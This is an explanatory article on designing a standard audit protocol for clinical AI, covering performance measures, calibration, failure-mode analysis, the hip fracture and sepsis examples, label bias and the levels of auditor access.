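# Auditing clinical AI: what a standard protocol for any type of model would need to contain

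## What a clinical AI audit is and what can be standardised

A clinical AI audit is a planned, documented examination of an AI system used in patient care. The auditors compare the system with criteria written beforehand and try to establish whether it works, for which patients it fails, and why. The developer, the hospital that uses the system, or an outsider can carry out the audit. Many such systems are in use. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least 377 health systems and providers in the United States had piloted or adopted generative AI tools by May 2025. Hospitals run these tools alongside older risk scores and image readers.

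The general definition of an audit comes from quality management. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2018), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering objective evidence and judging how far it meets the audit criteria. Those criteria can be laws, published standards or an organisation's own policies. ISO also classifies audits by who performs them. An organisation conducts a first-party audit of itself, a customer or other interested party conducts a second-party audit, and an independent body, such as a certifier or government agency, conducts a third-party audit. For example, a hospital that examines a vendor's product before renewing the contract is performing a second-party audit. The current edition of the guidelines (2026) keeps the same three types.

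An audit compares a measurement with criteria set in advance. A reviewer's report that an alert catches 60% of sepsis cases is a measurement, and it becomes an audit finding when the reviewer compares that figure with the share the hospital had already said it needs.

### Validation, clearance, trials and monitoring

Four other activities produce evidence about the same systems, and it is easy to take one of them for an audit.

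Developers validate a model while they build it. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) lists what a development team can check before any clinical evaluation: whether predicted risks match observed rates, how well the model handles missing data, and how performance varies between institutions and between patient groups. An audit includes many of the same checks, but the developer runs them on the data it has and sets the pass marks itself. *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* describes a hospital that takes the vendor's figures for a chest X-ray classifier and repeats the tests on its own scanners, care settings and patient groups.

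Regulatory clearance is permission to market a device for a stated use. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) read the public summaries of AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2021 and 2025. They looked for evidence on six principles: fairness, universality (whether the device works at other sites), traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. Of 519 summaries, 128 held no evidence on any of the six, and none covered all six. The team had already excluded another 586 summaries in which it found no relevant evidence. When those are included, about 65% of the 1,105 summaries had none. The study measures only what manufacturers publish. A company may have tested its device on different patient groups and left the results out of the summary, so the devices may be better than their summaries indicate. Still, a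 hospital cannot use these summaries in place of its own audit.

A clinical trial tests whether patients do better with the system than without it, and its main result is an average. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) explains that this matters less for a drug, because every patient receives the same molecule and the variation is in the patients. An AI system also reacts to small differences in its input, including differences unrelated to disease. The paper's example, a hip fracture detector, had an error rate of 2.5% overall but 50% on images of abnormal bones and joints. A trial could find that such a detector benefits patients without revealing the 50% error rate.

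Monitoring runs continuously. At the University Hospital of Bern, Noori and colleagues logged every output of BEACON, a model that warns intensive care staff of circulatory and respiratory failure. Clinicians had noticed frequent alarms just after admission, and the logs showed that 16.5% of all alarms came within the first hour. The team then withheld those alarms from physicians. The logs also showed that the predicted risk fell as the latest laboratory results aged from under 2 hours to over 22, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, a fault that nobody could have seen at the bedside.

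An audit on a fixed date could easily miss a pattern like that, but hospitals can repeat the audit and monitor the model in between. Some writers would instead merge auditing and monitoring. *Auditing and Monitoring Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Palama, Kadiri et al., 2026) treats auditing as a continuous governance process and rightly rejects the one-time certificate. However, its framework is a set of recommendations drawn from the literature, and auditing is hard to standardise if the term covers everything from a dashboard to a legal review. An examination with a beginning, an end and a written conclusion is easier to specify.

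### Three systems and one results table

A protocol for any type of model has to cover at least three kinds of system that have little in common on the inside:

- a risk score computed from health records, such as an alert that estimates each patient's chance of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection;
- an image classifier, such as the hip fracture detector;
- a language model that writes text, for instance a draft discharge summary for a doctor to check, which is one of the uses that Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, work through.

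The risk score might come from a regression formula or from hundreds of decision trees. The classifier is probably a neural network, and the language model may be available only through a vendor's interface, so auditors can't inspect it. These differences don't matter for much of an audit, because the auditor can work from a case-level results table. Each row covers one patient or case and records the model version, the output, the true outcome and the groups the patient belongs to.

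| Column | Sepsis alert | Hip fracture detector | Discharge summary writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | one admission | one X-ray | one hospital stay |
| Model version | version number | version number | version number, plus the instructions given to the model |
| Output | predicted risk, e.g. 14% | fracture or no fracture | a page of text |
| True outcome | sepsis or no sepsis | fracture or no fracture on expert review | no single right answer |
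| Groups | age, insurance, ward | age, scanner, bone deformity | age, first language, specialty |

The core of the protocol is the part that stays the same for every system, and it includes everything an auditor can calculate from this table. The core is architecture-agnostic, meaning that it uses only inputs, outputs and outcomes. Modules are the parts an auditor adds for one type of model or one task.

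Nothing quite like the table is in general use. The closest counterpart is MedLog, the logging protocol that Noori and colleagues used in Bern. It creates a record each time a model runs, with nine fields: header, model, user, target, inputs, internal artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback. The same fields work for risk scores, language models and chains of AI agents. It has been tried in four deployments, ranging from 15 patients in Ho Chi Minh City to 791,319 in New York. An auditor would still have to combine records, because the log has one row per run of the model and the audit needs one row per patient or per decision. In Bern, 212 patients generated 223,840 records, about a thousand each. Somebody has to set a rule for combining them, such as whether one alarm in four days counts as a detection, and two auditors with different rules would report different results for the same system.

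### The core measures on an invented sepsis alert

In a hypothetical example, a hospital audits a sepsis alert on 10,000 admissions, of which 600 involved sepsis. The alert fires when the predicted risk is at or above a threshold, here 10%. It flags 1,000 admissions, of which 360 involved sepsis. Subtraction gives the other three cells of the two-by-two table: 640 admissions flagged without sepsis, 240 with sepsis that the alert missed, and 8,760 without sepsis that were not flagged.

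| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 360 | 640 | 1,000 |
| No alert | 240 | 8,760 | 9,000 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, here 360 of 600, or 60%. The system misses the other 240. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 8,760 of 9,400, or 93.2%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 360 of 1,000, or 36%, so nearly two in three alerts are false.

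Plain accuracy, the share of all patients whom the system classifies correctly, is 9,120 out of 10,000, or 91.2%. A system that never raised an alert would score higher, at 94%. Accuracy is less useful the rarer the condition is.

Positive predictive value has a different weakness. It depends on how common the condition is, so a value measured at one hospital may not hold at another. Suppose a second hospital uses the same alert, with the same sensitivity and specificity, but only 200 of its 10,000 admissions involve sepsis. The alert catches 120 of them and fires falsely on about 667 other admissions, so its positive predictive value drops to about 15%. The formula is the same for both hospitals, but nurses at the second will answer more than five false alarms for every true one.

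These measures all depend on the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. The 600 patients with sepsis and the 9,400 without form 5.64 million pairs of one patient from each group, and AUROC is the share of these pairs that the system ranks in the right order. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

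AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it does not measure whether the predicted risks are the right size. If a software update halved every prediction, the order of the patients would not change and neither would the AUROC. But the alert, which fires at a predicted risk of 10%, would now fire only for patients whose risk the old version put at 20% or more, and it would miss more cases. Auditors can check the size of the predictions by measuring calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs. If a well-calibrated alert gives a group of patients a risk of about 10%, about one in ten of them turns out to have sepsis. There are several ways to measure calibration.

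The invented alert is realistic. Wong and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis model on outside data. *Toward universal representations of the living* summarises their findings as modest discrimination (how well the model ranks patients, measured by AUROC), poor calibration, a heavy load of alerts, and many missed cases at the usual threshold.

### Where the core stops

The core needs every column to be filled in, but the true outcome is often missing. Liu and colleagues point out that hospitals do not routinely establish the truth for every case in live use, so auditors may have to rely on weaker sources such as adverse event registers and user feedback. For the sepsis alert, somebody must decide which of the 9,000 unflagged patients had sepsis, because sensitivity cannot be calculated without the total number of patients who had it. This difficulty affects every type of model, but two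 others depend on the type.

Attribution methods, one kind of explanation tool, assign parts of an input a share in the model's output, for example by crediting most of a high sepsis score to a blood test. Bakumenko and colleagues distinguish model-agnostic methods, such as LIME and SHAP, from methods tied to one design, such as Integrated Gradients for neural networks. LIME and SHAP can in principle be applied to any model, but they work by altering the input and running the model again. The auditor therefore needs more than a finished results table and must have at least black-box access, the ability to submit cases and see outputs. The results also differ in form, and a protocol cannot set one requirement for both a weighted list of laboratory values and a heat map over an X-ray, because they share no scale.

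Free text is harder still because it has no single score. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues rate health text on accuracy, safety and usefulness. An answer can be accurate but unsafe, for example if it correctly gives someone the details needed for self-harm. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of language models and clinical AI agents, breaks each clinical decision into small parts. A separate language model rates each part for clinical validity, from 0 to 2, and potential harm, from 0 to 3. The whole decision takes the lowest validity rating and the highest harm rating of any part, and a harm rating of 2 or more marks it as potentially unsafe.

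Scoring by the worst part rather than the average is a major clinical judgement. A treatment plan with nineteen sound statements and one dangerous dose would have an average validity of 1.9 out of 2, but it would score 0 under the worst-part rule.

Once the ratings exist, an auditor can add them to the results table as extra columns and use the core as before, to calculate what share of texts are potentially unsafe and whether that share is higher for older patients. The ratings themselves, and any assurance that the rater is reliable, belong in a module because the core cannot supply them.

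### From SMACTR to the proposals of 2026

The idea of a fixed procedure with variable tests goes back to *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020). Most of them worked at Google, and they wrote for companies that wanted to examine their own products before launch. Their framework, SMACTR, is named after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. They meant it for any kind of AI and illustrated it with two invented cases, a photo booth that detects smiles and a tool that screens for child abuse. A company using the framework judges its product against its own declared principles.

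Raji and colleagues argued for a fixed method because audit results depend on human judgement, which lets companies dismiss them. Surveys of tax compliance suggest that a fixed and vetted method is one of the most effective ways to make companies respect the outcome, but this evidence comes from another field, where auditors have legal backing. SMACTR itself fixed the method only in part, since Raji and colleagues expected "high variability in approach" at the testing stage. They also conceded that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit.

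Liu and colleagues adapted SMACTR for medicine in 2022. They kept its five stages but replaced the company principles with clinical errors and their consequences. They also divided the work between developers, who can change the model, and users, who can change only how they deploy it. They think black-box access gives most of the benefit of access to the code.

Later proposals standardise different parts of an audit. MedLog (2025) standardises the record. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) automates the choice of tests. A language model reads a description of the clinical task, uses self-debate to choose suitable measures, picks from a catalogue of 22 simulated disturbances to the data, and writes a specification that others can rerun. The audit takes five to ten minutes on a laptop. *A Framework for Trustworthy Healthcare AI* (Vashisht,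 2026) comes closest to a core with modules. It has one set of disclosures for all systems and separate minimum requirements for conventional clinical models and for language models.

### One minimum standard, or tests for each system

Vashisht wants every vendor to report the same things so that purchasers can compare products. Others argue for a common standard because current guidance is inconsistent. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) warned in its *Blueprint for Trustworthy AI* (2024) that conflicting guidelines can feed distrust among clinicians and patients. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies*, a July 2026 review by López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues, found 46 frameworks for evaluating clinical AI, most of them for research use. Only 15.9% included clinical indicators such as predictive values or calibration, which a ward would need.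 The review also calls for standardised frameworks.

Liu and colleagues, however, call testing "the hardest part of the process to standardise", because each system faces different risks. The hip fracture detector is an example. No general checklist would have listed abnormal bones and joints, and the auditor found that group by looking through the errors. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues reject universal cut-offs and say that clinical and development teams should set the passing thresholds for each application according to its risk. Nearly all of them are Google employees, and a developer has an obvious interest in setting its own pass marks, but their reasoning holds up regardless. They also warn that the questions in a fixed benchmark can leak into a model's training data, after which a good score proves little. This is a reason to avoid a universal set of test questions, but every hospital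 could still calculate the same measures on its own recent patients.

So the two camps are partly talking about different things. A standard can specify the columns of the results table and the formulas, and it can require results to be reported by patient group. Liu and colleagues do not object to any of this. A standard cannot specify the search for a system's peculiar failures in the same way, but it can require someone to do the search and record how they did it.

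Their main disagreement is over the pass mark. A sensitivity of 60% may be acceptable for an alert that backs up nurses' own screening but unacceptable for one that replaces it, so there is good reason not to set 60% as the rule for every hospital. A rule could still require each hospital to name its figure before it sees the results. Few seem to do so voluntarily. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a systematic review, found no study that had set a minimum performance for its patient groups in advance.

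## Setting the scope, mapping the risks and gathering the evidence

The medical algorithmic audit that Liu and colleagues propose has three phases before testing. In scoping, the auditors write down what the system is for. In mapping, they list the ways it could fail and rank them. In artifact collection, they gather the documents, data and access the tests need. The developer and the hospital have different jobs in each phase, because the developer knows the model and the hospital knows what happens to its patients.

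### Scoping

Scoping produces two short documents. One is the intended use statement, which regulators require and the developer writes. It names the task, the patients, the users and the setting. The hospital then checks whether its planned use fits the statement, and the auditors closely test any group of cases where it doesn't.

*Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) describes the hip fracture detector that Liu and colleagues use as their example. The team trained it on pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia and excluded hips with metal implants because fractures look different there. This removed 18,981 of 69,344 hip images, more than a quarter. A hospital that knew the product only as a "hip fracture detector" might well use it on patients with implants.

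The second document, the intended impact statement, describes what should improve if the system works. The developer can anticipate these improvements, but the hospital is better placed to define them. For the hip fracture detector, the aims included faster admission and surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. Another hospital may want different things from the same product and would then measure success differently. The auditors also name any outcome they would never accept, comparable to operating on the wrong limb.

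For the invented sepsis alert, the intended use might be to estimate the risk of sepsis in adults on general wards, so that a nurse checks every patient whose risk reaches 10%. The intended impact would be earlier antibiotics for patients with sepsis. If the hospital also plans to use the alert in its children's ward, the auditors would find a mismatch with the intended use, which covers only adults.

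### Which error matters most

How serious each kind of error is depends on what staff do after an alert, and this determines which performance measure matters most. The hypothetical alert missed 240 patients with sepsis and flagged 640 without it.

- If the alert prompts a nurse to check the patient, a false alert costs a few minutes and a missed case can cost a life. Sensitivity comes first, followed by the number of alerts, because overloaded nurses may start to ignore them.
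- If the alert started antibiotics automatically, 640 patients would receive drugs they did not need. Positive predictive value, here 36%, would come first.
- If the screen showed doctors a percentage and left the decision to them, calibration would come first, because a doctor who reads "10%" will act on that number.

The way an audit counts uncertain readings can change its headline result. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues wanted to spare patients the extra scans that follow an unclear X-ray, so they counted a radiologist's reading as positive only if it was "definitely fracture". On that rule, the five radiologists had an AUROC of 0.969 and the model 0.994. When the team also counted equivocal readings of a fracture as positive, the radiologists' AUROC rose to 0.985, which cut the model's lead by nearly two-thirds. The first rule suits the stated purpose, but a hospital that wants to use the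 model for something else should look at the second.

### Mapping and the risk priority number

In the mapping phase, the developer describes how data reach the model and lists the model's known faults, including unpublished ones. The hospital describes what happens in a patient's care before and after each output, which patients or inputs are unusual, and where staff could catch an error. The two sides also agree on the people and resources the audit needs.

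They then combine this knowledge in a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a method from engineering. For each step in a process, the team writes down how it could fail, why, and with what consequences. It gives each failure several scores and combines them, usually by multiplying, into a risk priority number. The main document from this phase is the ranked list of risks.

Each failure normally gets three scores, for its severity, how often it occurs, and how likely staff are to detect it before it does harm. Hospitals already use such scales elsewhere. *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, a study of drug dispensing at a teaching hospital in Sri Lanka, uses a Canadian scale for severity, frequency and detectability. The hip fracture audit scored only severity and occurrence. Staff could not easily have detected most of the failures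 in the existing workflow, so the detection scores would have been nearly the same for every risk.

That audit scored severity and occurrence from 1 to 4. A severity of 1 meant a minor failure, with no injury and no need to intervene, and a 4 meant a catastrophic failure that could cause injury or death and an extreme loss of trust. An occurrence of 1 meant at most once in six months, and a 4 meant several times in one day.

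The sepsis team could use the same scale and define the middle scores itself, for example by giving an occurrence score of 3 to anything that happens at least weekly. Suppose the hospital's 10,000 admissions, 600 of them with sepsis, cover one year. The team does not yet know the alert's sensitivity, but anything below about 91% means more than one missed case a week. Evidence from elsewhere suggests that it will be lower. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that the Epic sepsis model, which Wong and colleagues tested, missed 67% of cases.

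The table shows three risks and adds a detection score for each. A score of 1 means staff would notice the failure at once, and a 4 means they would probably not notice it before patients were harmed.

| Failure | Possible cause | Consequence | Severity | Occurrence | Severity × occurrence | Detection | All three multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert for a patient with sepsis | Blood results not back yet | Late antibiotics, possible death | 4 | 3 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
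| Alert for a patient without sepsis | Fast heart rate after surgery | Needless tests, lost nursing time | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Scores become unreliable | Hospital changes its coding system | Alert fails for many patients at once | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

An Epic algorithm for predicting sepsis illustrates the third risk. *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (The Lancet Digital Health, 2022) describes an investigation by the news outlet STAT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that the algorithm's AUROC fell over ten years from 0.73 to 0.53, barely better than chance. The causes included changes in hospital coding, patient data and how staff worked.

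The coding change ranks last with two scores but moves above false alerts with three. The order depends on a choice the team made before it had any data, which is one reason to treat the numbers with caution.

Liu and colleagues say that the risk priority number is not a measure of safety and that nobody should set a cut-off for an acceptable one, because the scores are subjective and the combined value is arbitrary. They also note that earlier clinical uses of FMEA raised doubts about whether the results are reproducible and complete. Because the scores are multiplied, a severity of 4 with an occurrence of 1 gives the same result as a severity of 1 with an occurrence of 4, so a failure that rarely happens but kills a patient can rank the same as a minor one that happens every day.

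The number is still useful for deciding what to test first. Some important groups, such as patients with an unusual form of a disease, have no label in the hospital's records, so someone has to find their cases by hand. The ranking helps the team decide which groups justify that work. The number also gives the team a baseline if the next audit uses the same scale.

### What the hip fracture audit found

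Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested their detector, a neural network trained on 45,786 hip images, in three ways. They compared it with radiologists on 200 hips with fractures and 200 without. They ran it on 81 X-rays from Stanford University Medical Center. They also audited it, and the audit included an FMEA, comparisons of its performance across groups of patients and of fractures, and a radiologist's review of every error it made on the 400 hips.

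The radiologist reviewed ten errors, nine missed fractures and one false alarm, and noticed that abnormal bones and joints came up more often than expected. The team went back through the images and found six such cases, three of which the model had got wrong. The 50% error rate is based on only three errors, and it is probably too high because the radiologist picked out the group after seeing the mistakes. The team presents the finding as a lead to follow up. Liu and colleagues suggest further monitoring, and possibly excluding deformed hips from the intended use if the problem is confirmed.

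Another of the missed fractures was so badly displaced that even a lay person would have seen that the image was abnormal, Oakden-Rayner told The Lancet Digital Health. The group comparison did not reveal this error, because the AUROC for severely displaced fractures rounded to 1.000, so someone had to look at the image to find it.

In the Stanford test, the model missed a much larger share of fractures even though its AUROC barely fell, from 0.994 to 0.980. At a threshold of 0.62, which the team had fixed beforehand using development data, it caught 95.5% of the fractures in the Adelaide set but only 75.0% (30 of 40) of those from Stanford. With so few fractures, the true figure for Stanford could be anywhere from about 60% to 86%, but even 86% would be a serious loss. The team judged that the drop would make the system clinically unusable there.

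The model still scored nearly all the Stanford fractures above the healthy hips, and AUROC measures only this ranking, but a quarter of the fractures scored below 0.62. When the team lowered the threshold to 0.0001, sensitivity rose to 97.4% and specificity fell from 100% to 87.8%. They chose that value after seeing the results, so a hospital would have to confirm it on new cases. It is unclear why the scores were lower. In *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, a doctoral thesis that includes an earlier version of the paper, Oakden-Rayner (2021) says that the team had no reasonable explanation.

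### The evidence to request

A hospital needs its own cases to discover a shift like that, because the vendor's documents cannot show it. It gathers these cases, along with the rest of the audit evidence, during the artifact collection phase.

| Evidence | Who supplies it | For the sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and intended impact | Developer and hospital | Adults on general wards; nurse check at 10%; earlier antibiotics |
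| Data descriptions | Developer for training and test data, hospital for its own | Which hospitals and years, how many missing values, how each blood result reaches the model |
| Local test cases | Hospital | The 10,000 admissions |
| Outcome labels | Hospital | Sepsis or no sepsis, by which definition and on whose judgement |
| Group variables | Hospital | Age, insurance, ward |
| Model version | Developer | Version number, threshold, date of the last change |
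| Earlier evaluations | Developer and hospital | Test reports, complaints, previous audits |

The data descriptions consist of a datasheet, which explains how a dataset was collected, selected and labelled, and a data flow diagram, which traces the data from their source to the model, including any cases discarded along the way. Liu and colleagues give the full training data a low priority because developers guard them for commercial reasons and errors on training cases have little to do with errors in use. A datasheet is less sensitive and can show which patients were scarce in the training data. The STANDING Together recommendations, a 2024 international consensus on health datasets, also include documenting who is in a dataset and who is missing. A short model card can hold the basic facts about the model.

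Auditors should ask for group variables early, because they can't compare groups that nobody recorded. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had no data on race or ethnicity for the Adelaide patients and no record of the exact X-ray equipment, so they could not test whether the detector worked equally well across those groups or machines.

### When the label itself is wrong

Every measure in the core compares the model's output with the outcome label, so a faulty label can make a harmful model look good. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients with complex needs for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) uses its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. The system automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th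 percentile.

The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and the health systems treated cost as a stand-in for need. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the scores with the patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. This gap arose because the health system spent less on Black patients, $1,801 less a year than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were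 equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the same data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of those ranked highest by the model that predicted cost, and 26.7% of those ranked highest by the model that predicted active chronic conditions. The manufacturer found the same bias when it checked the original findings on its own 3.7 million patients. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients, at a given score, by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

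An auditor who had entered costs in the outcome column would have passed this algorithm. Mondal and Bhardwaj call the general error proxy displacement, in which something easy to measure replaces what matters. The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because doctors can record only the illnesses they diagnose, and patients with poor access to care may have more undiagnosed illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also compared blood pressure, blood sugar and other laboratory values, and again found that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

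The sepsis alert has a similar weakness if the hospital takes its labels from discharge codes. When the alert stays silent and the doctors also miss the sepsis, the case counts as a correct negative. Flagged patients get more blood tests, so doctors find more of their sepsis. Both effects make the alert's sensitivity look better than it is. To check, clinicians who cannot see the alerts could review a random sample of charts against a written definition of sepsis. If the 9,000 unflagged admissions include 240 sepsis cases, the clinicians should find about 13 in a sample of 500. If they find 40, the discharge codes have left out many of the cases that the alert missed.

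### How much access auditors need

Liu and colleagues think black-box access gives most of the benefit of seeing the code, so they want developers to provide it through a web portal or programming interface. Intellectual property concerns usually rule out fuller access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access. They distinguish four kinds of access, and the table adds the case where auditors have only finished results.

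| Access | What auditors get | Audit steps it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Results table only | Past outputs and outcomes | Core measures, comparisons between patient groups, review of errors |
| Black-box | The ability to submit cases and see outputs | Tests on new local cases, altered inputs, LIME and SHAP |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind a language model's words | Searches for failures that use this information |
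| White-box | Full access to the model's parameters and internal calculations, and the ability to retrain it | Heat maps based on internal calculations, more efficient searches for failures, retraining to expose hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation, internal test results | Checks of training labels, data handling and development decisions |

Casper and colleagues argue against relying on black-box access for several reasons. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they may miss rare failures. They also cannot test the parts of a system separately, such as a language model and the filter that screens its answers. A developer who knows the test cases can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying fault. Explanations built from inputs and outputs alone are often unreliable.

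The hip fracture audit mostly supports Liu and colleagues. The team had built the model and had full access to it, but the important findings did not depend on that. Anyone with the images and results could have spotted the abnormal bones and the displaced fracture, and black-box access would have been enough to discover the loss of sensitivity at Stanford. Internal access allowed the team to make heat maps of the regions that influenced the model. The maps suggested that the model relied on the inner edge of the thigh bone's neck and might miss a displaced fracture if the fragments formed a smooth curve, though the team warned that little could be concluded from a single error.

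The cost algorithm is a harder case for them. An auditor with scores and health records could have seen that Black patients were sicker than white patients at the same score, but explaining and fixing the gap required knowing that the developer had trained the algorithm to predict cost. Obermeyer and colleagues learned this from information about the algorithm's design and did not need its parameters. Casper and colleagues call this outside-the-box access. Liu and colleagues also ask for datasheets, model summaries and earlier evaluations, so the two papers are closer on this point than their positions on black-box audits suggest.

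They differ most on access to a model's internals, where the type of system matters. Much of Casper and colleagues' concern is about general-purpose language models, which accept almost any text and may have abilities that ordinary questions do not reveal. A sepsis alert with a fixed list of inputs is less likely to have such hidden abilities. For systems whose owners fear theft, Casper and colleagues describe a compromise in which auditors can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its parameters.

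A common protocol could therefore require black-box access and the documents listed above for every system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also argues for black-box access as the minimum, partly because it works for any type of model and partly because querying an AI system repeatedly is easy. White-box access would belong in a module for language models and for any system with a serious failure that the auditors cannot explain from outside. The hospital should keep its test cases from the vendor until the audit is over. It should also negotiate access before signing the contract, because its legal rights to demand access later may be weak.

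## Measuring accuracy and calibration

Once the results table is complete, auditors can choose from dozens of performance measures, and their choice can change the verdict. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, compared 32 measures for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome. The final version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), appeared in The Lancet Digital Health and makes the same recommendations. Every report should contain:

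- the AUROC;
- a calibration plot, which compares predicted risks with observed rates;
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit, which weighs the cases a model catches against its false alarms;
- a plot of the predicted risks, drawn separately for patients with and without the condition.

Van Calster and colleagues judged measures mainly by whether they are proper, meaning that on average no other predictions can score better than the true probabilities. Plain accuracy fails this test. In a simulation where the patients' true risks were known and about 30% had the condition, the team classified everyone with a risk of at least 10% as positive. The true risks gave an accuracy of 40.8%. When the team pushed all risks below 50% towards zero and the rest towards one, accuracy rose to 73.7%. The distorted predictions missed far more patients, but accuracy gives missed patients and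 false alarms equal weight. The F1 score, a combination of sensitivity and positive predictive value popular in computer science, has the same fault and also leaves out patients correctly classified as negative.

Sensitivity, specificity and the predictive values are not proper measures either, and Van Calster and colleagues treat them as optional, to report only in pairs. An audit should still require them, because the hospital needs to know how many patients the alert will miss and how many false alarms its nurses will answer, and the AUROC gives neither number. Reporting in pairs also exposes the easiest trick a vendor can use, which is to lower the threshold to raise sensitivity, because specificity will usually fall.

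Nearly all of these figures need a confidence interval, a range that shows how far chance could have moved the result. The bootstrap can produce one for any measure and any type of model. For the invented sepsis alert, the auditor draws 10,000 rows at random from the results table, allowing repeats, and recalculates the measure. The auditor does this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If some patients have several admissions, the auditor should draw patients instead of admissions. The interval is about 56% to 64% for the alert's sensitivity of 60%, and about 33% to 39% for its positive predictive value of 36%. Early guidance was to have at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group, and the alert's 600 sepsis cases are well above that.

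### Why AUROC is not enough

Halving every prediction leaves the AUROC unchanged, and so does any other rescaling that keeps patients in the same order. To see why, write pᵢ for the score of a patient with sepsis and pⱼ for the score of a patient without it:

AUROC = (number of pairs with pᵢ > pⱼ + half the number of ties) ÷ (number of pairs)

Replacing every score p with g(p), where g is any function that gives a higher output for a higher input, such as p², does not change the AUROC. Every pair counts as it did before, because g(pᵢ) is greater than g(pⱼ) only when pᵢ is greater than pⱼ. Van Calster and colleagues give an example from ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its predictions by 100 would leave its AUROC at 0.91, but doctors who followed the new numbers would advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

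Some researchers also object that AUROC is misleading when a condition is rare. They prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against sensitivity. Van Calster and colleagues disagree, arguing that how rare a disease is and how serious the errors are are separate matters, and that AUROC is not meant to measure the seriousness of errors. The area under the precision-recall curve also changes with prevalence, so hospitals with different patients cannot easily compare their results. This argument seems right, provided that nobody takes a high AUROC to mean that most alerts will be correct.

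### Calibration from the weakest level to the strongest

The invented alert overestimates risk in both groups of patients:

| Group | Admissions | Mean predicted risk | Observed sepsis rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 45% | 36% |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 5% | 2.7% |
| All | 10,000 | 9% | 6% |

Statisticians distinguish four levels of calibration, and each is harder to reach than the one before.

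**Mean calibration** requires the average predicted risk to match the overall rate. The usual measure is the ratio of observed to expected cases, where yᵢ is 1 for a patient with the condition and 0 for a patient without it:

O:E = Σyᵢ ÷ Σpᵢ

The alert predicted 900 cases and 600 occurred, so its ratio is 0.67. A value below 1 means that the model overestimates risk. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women and found a ratio of 1.23, which means that 23% more tumours were malignant than it predicted. A model can easily achieve a ratio of 1 and still be useless. If the alert gave every patient a risk of 6%, it would have perfect mean calibration but would not distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

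**Weak calibration** also requires the predictions to have the right spread. Auditors check it on the log-odds scale, where a risk p becomes ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), by fitting two logistic regressions to the results table:

log-odds of the outcome = a + log-odds of p

log-odds of the outcome = c + b × log-odds of p

The calibration intercept, a, should be 0, and a negative value means predictions are too high on average. The calibration slope, b, should be 1. A slope below 1 means predictions are too extreme, with risk overestimated for the patients at highest risk and underestimated for those at lowest risk. This is a common sign that a model is overfitted to its training data. A slope above 1 means predictions are too close together.

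Suppose, for simplicity, that every flagged patient scored 45% and every other patient scored 5%. The intercept would then be about −0.52 and the slope about 1.10. The slope is above 1 because the scores are nearly double the actual risk for unflagged patients but only a quarter too high for flagged patients.

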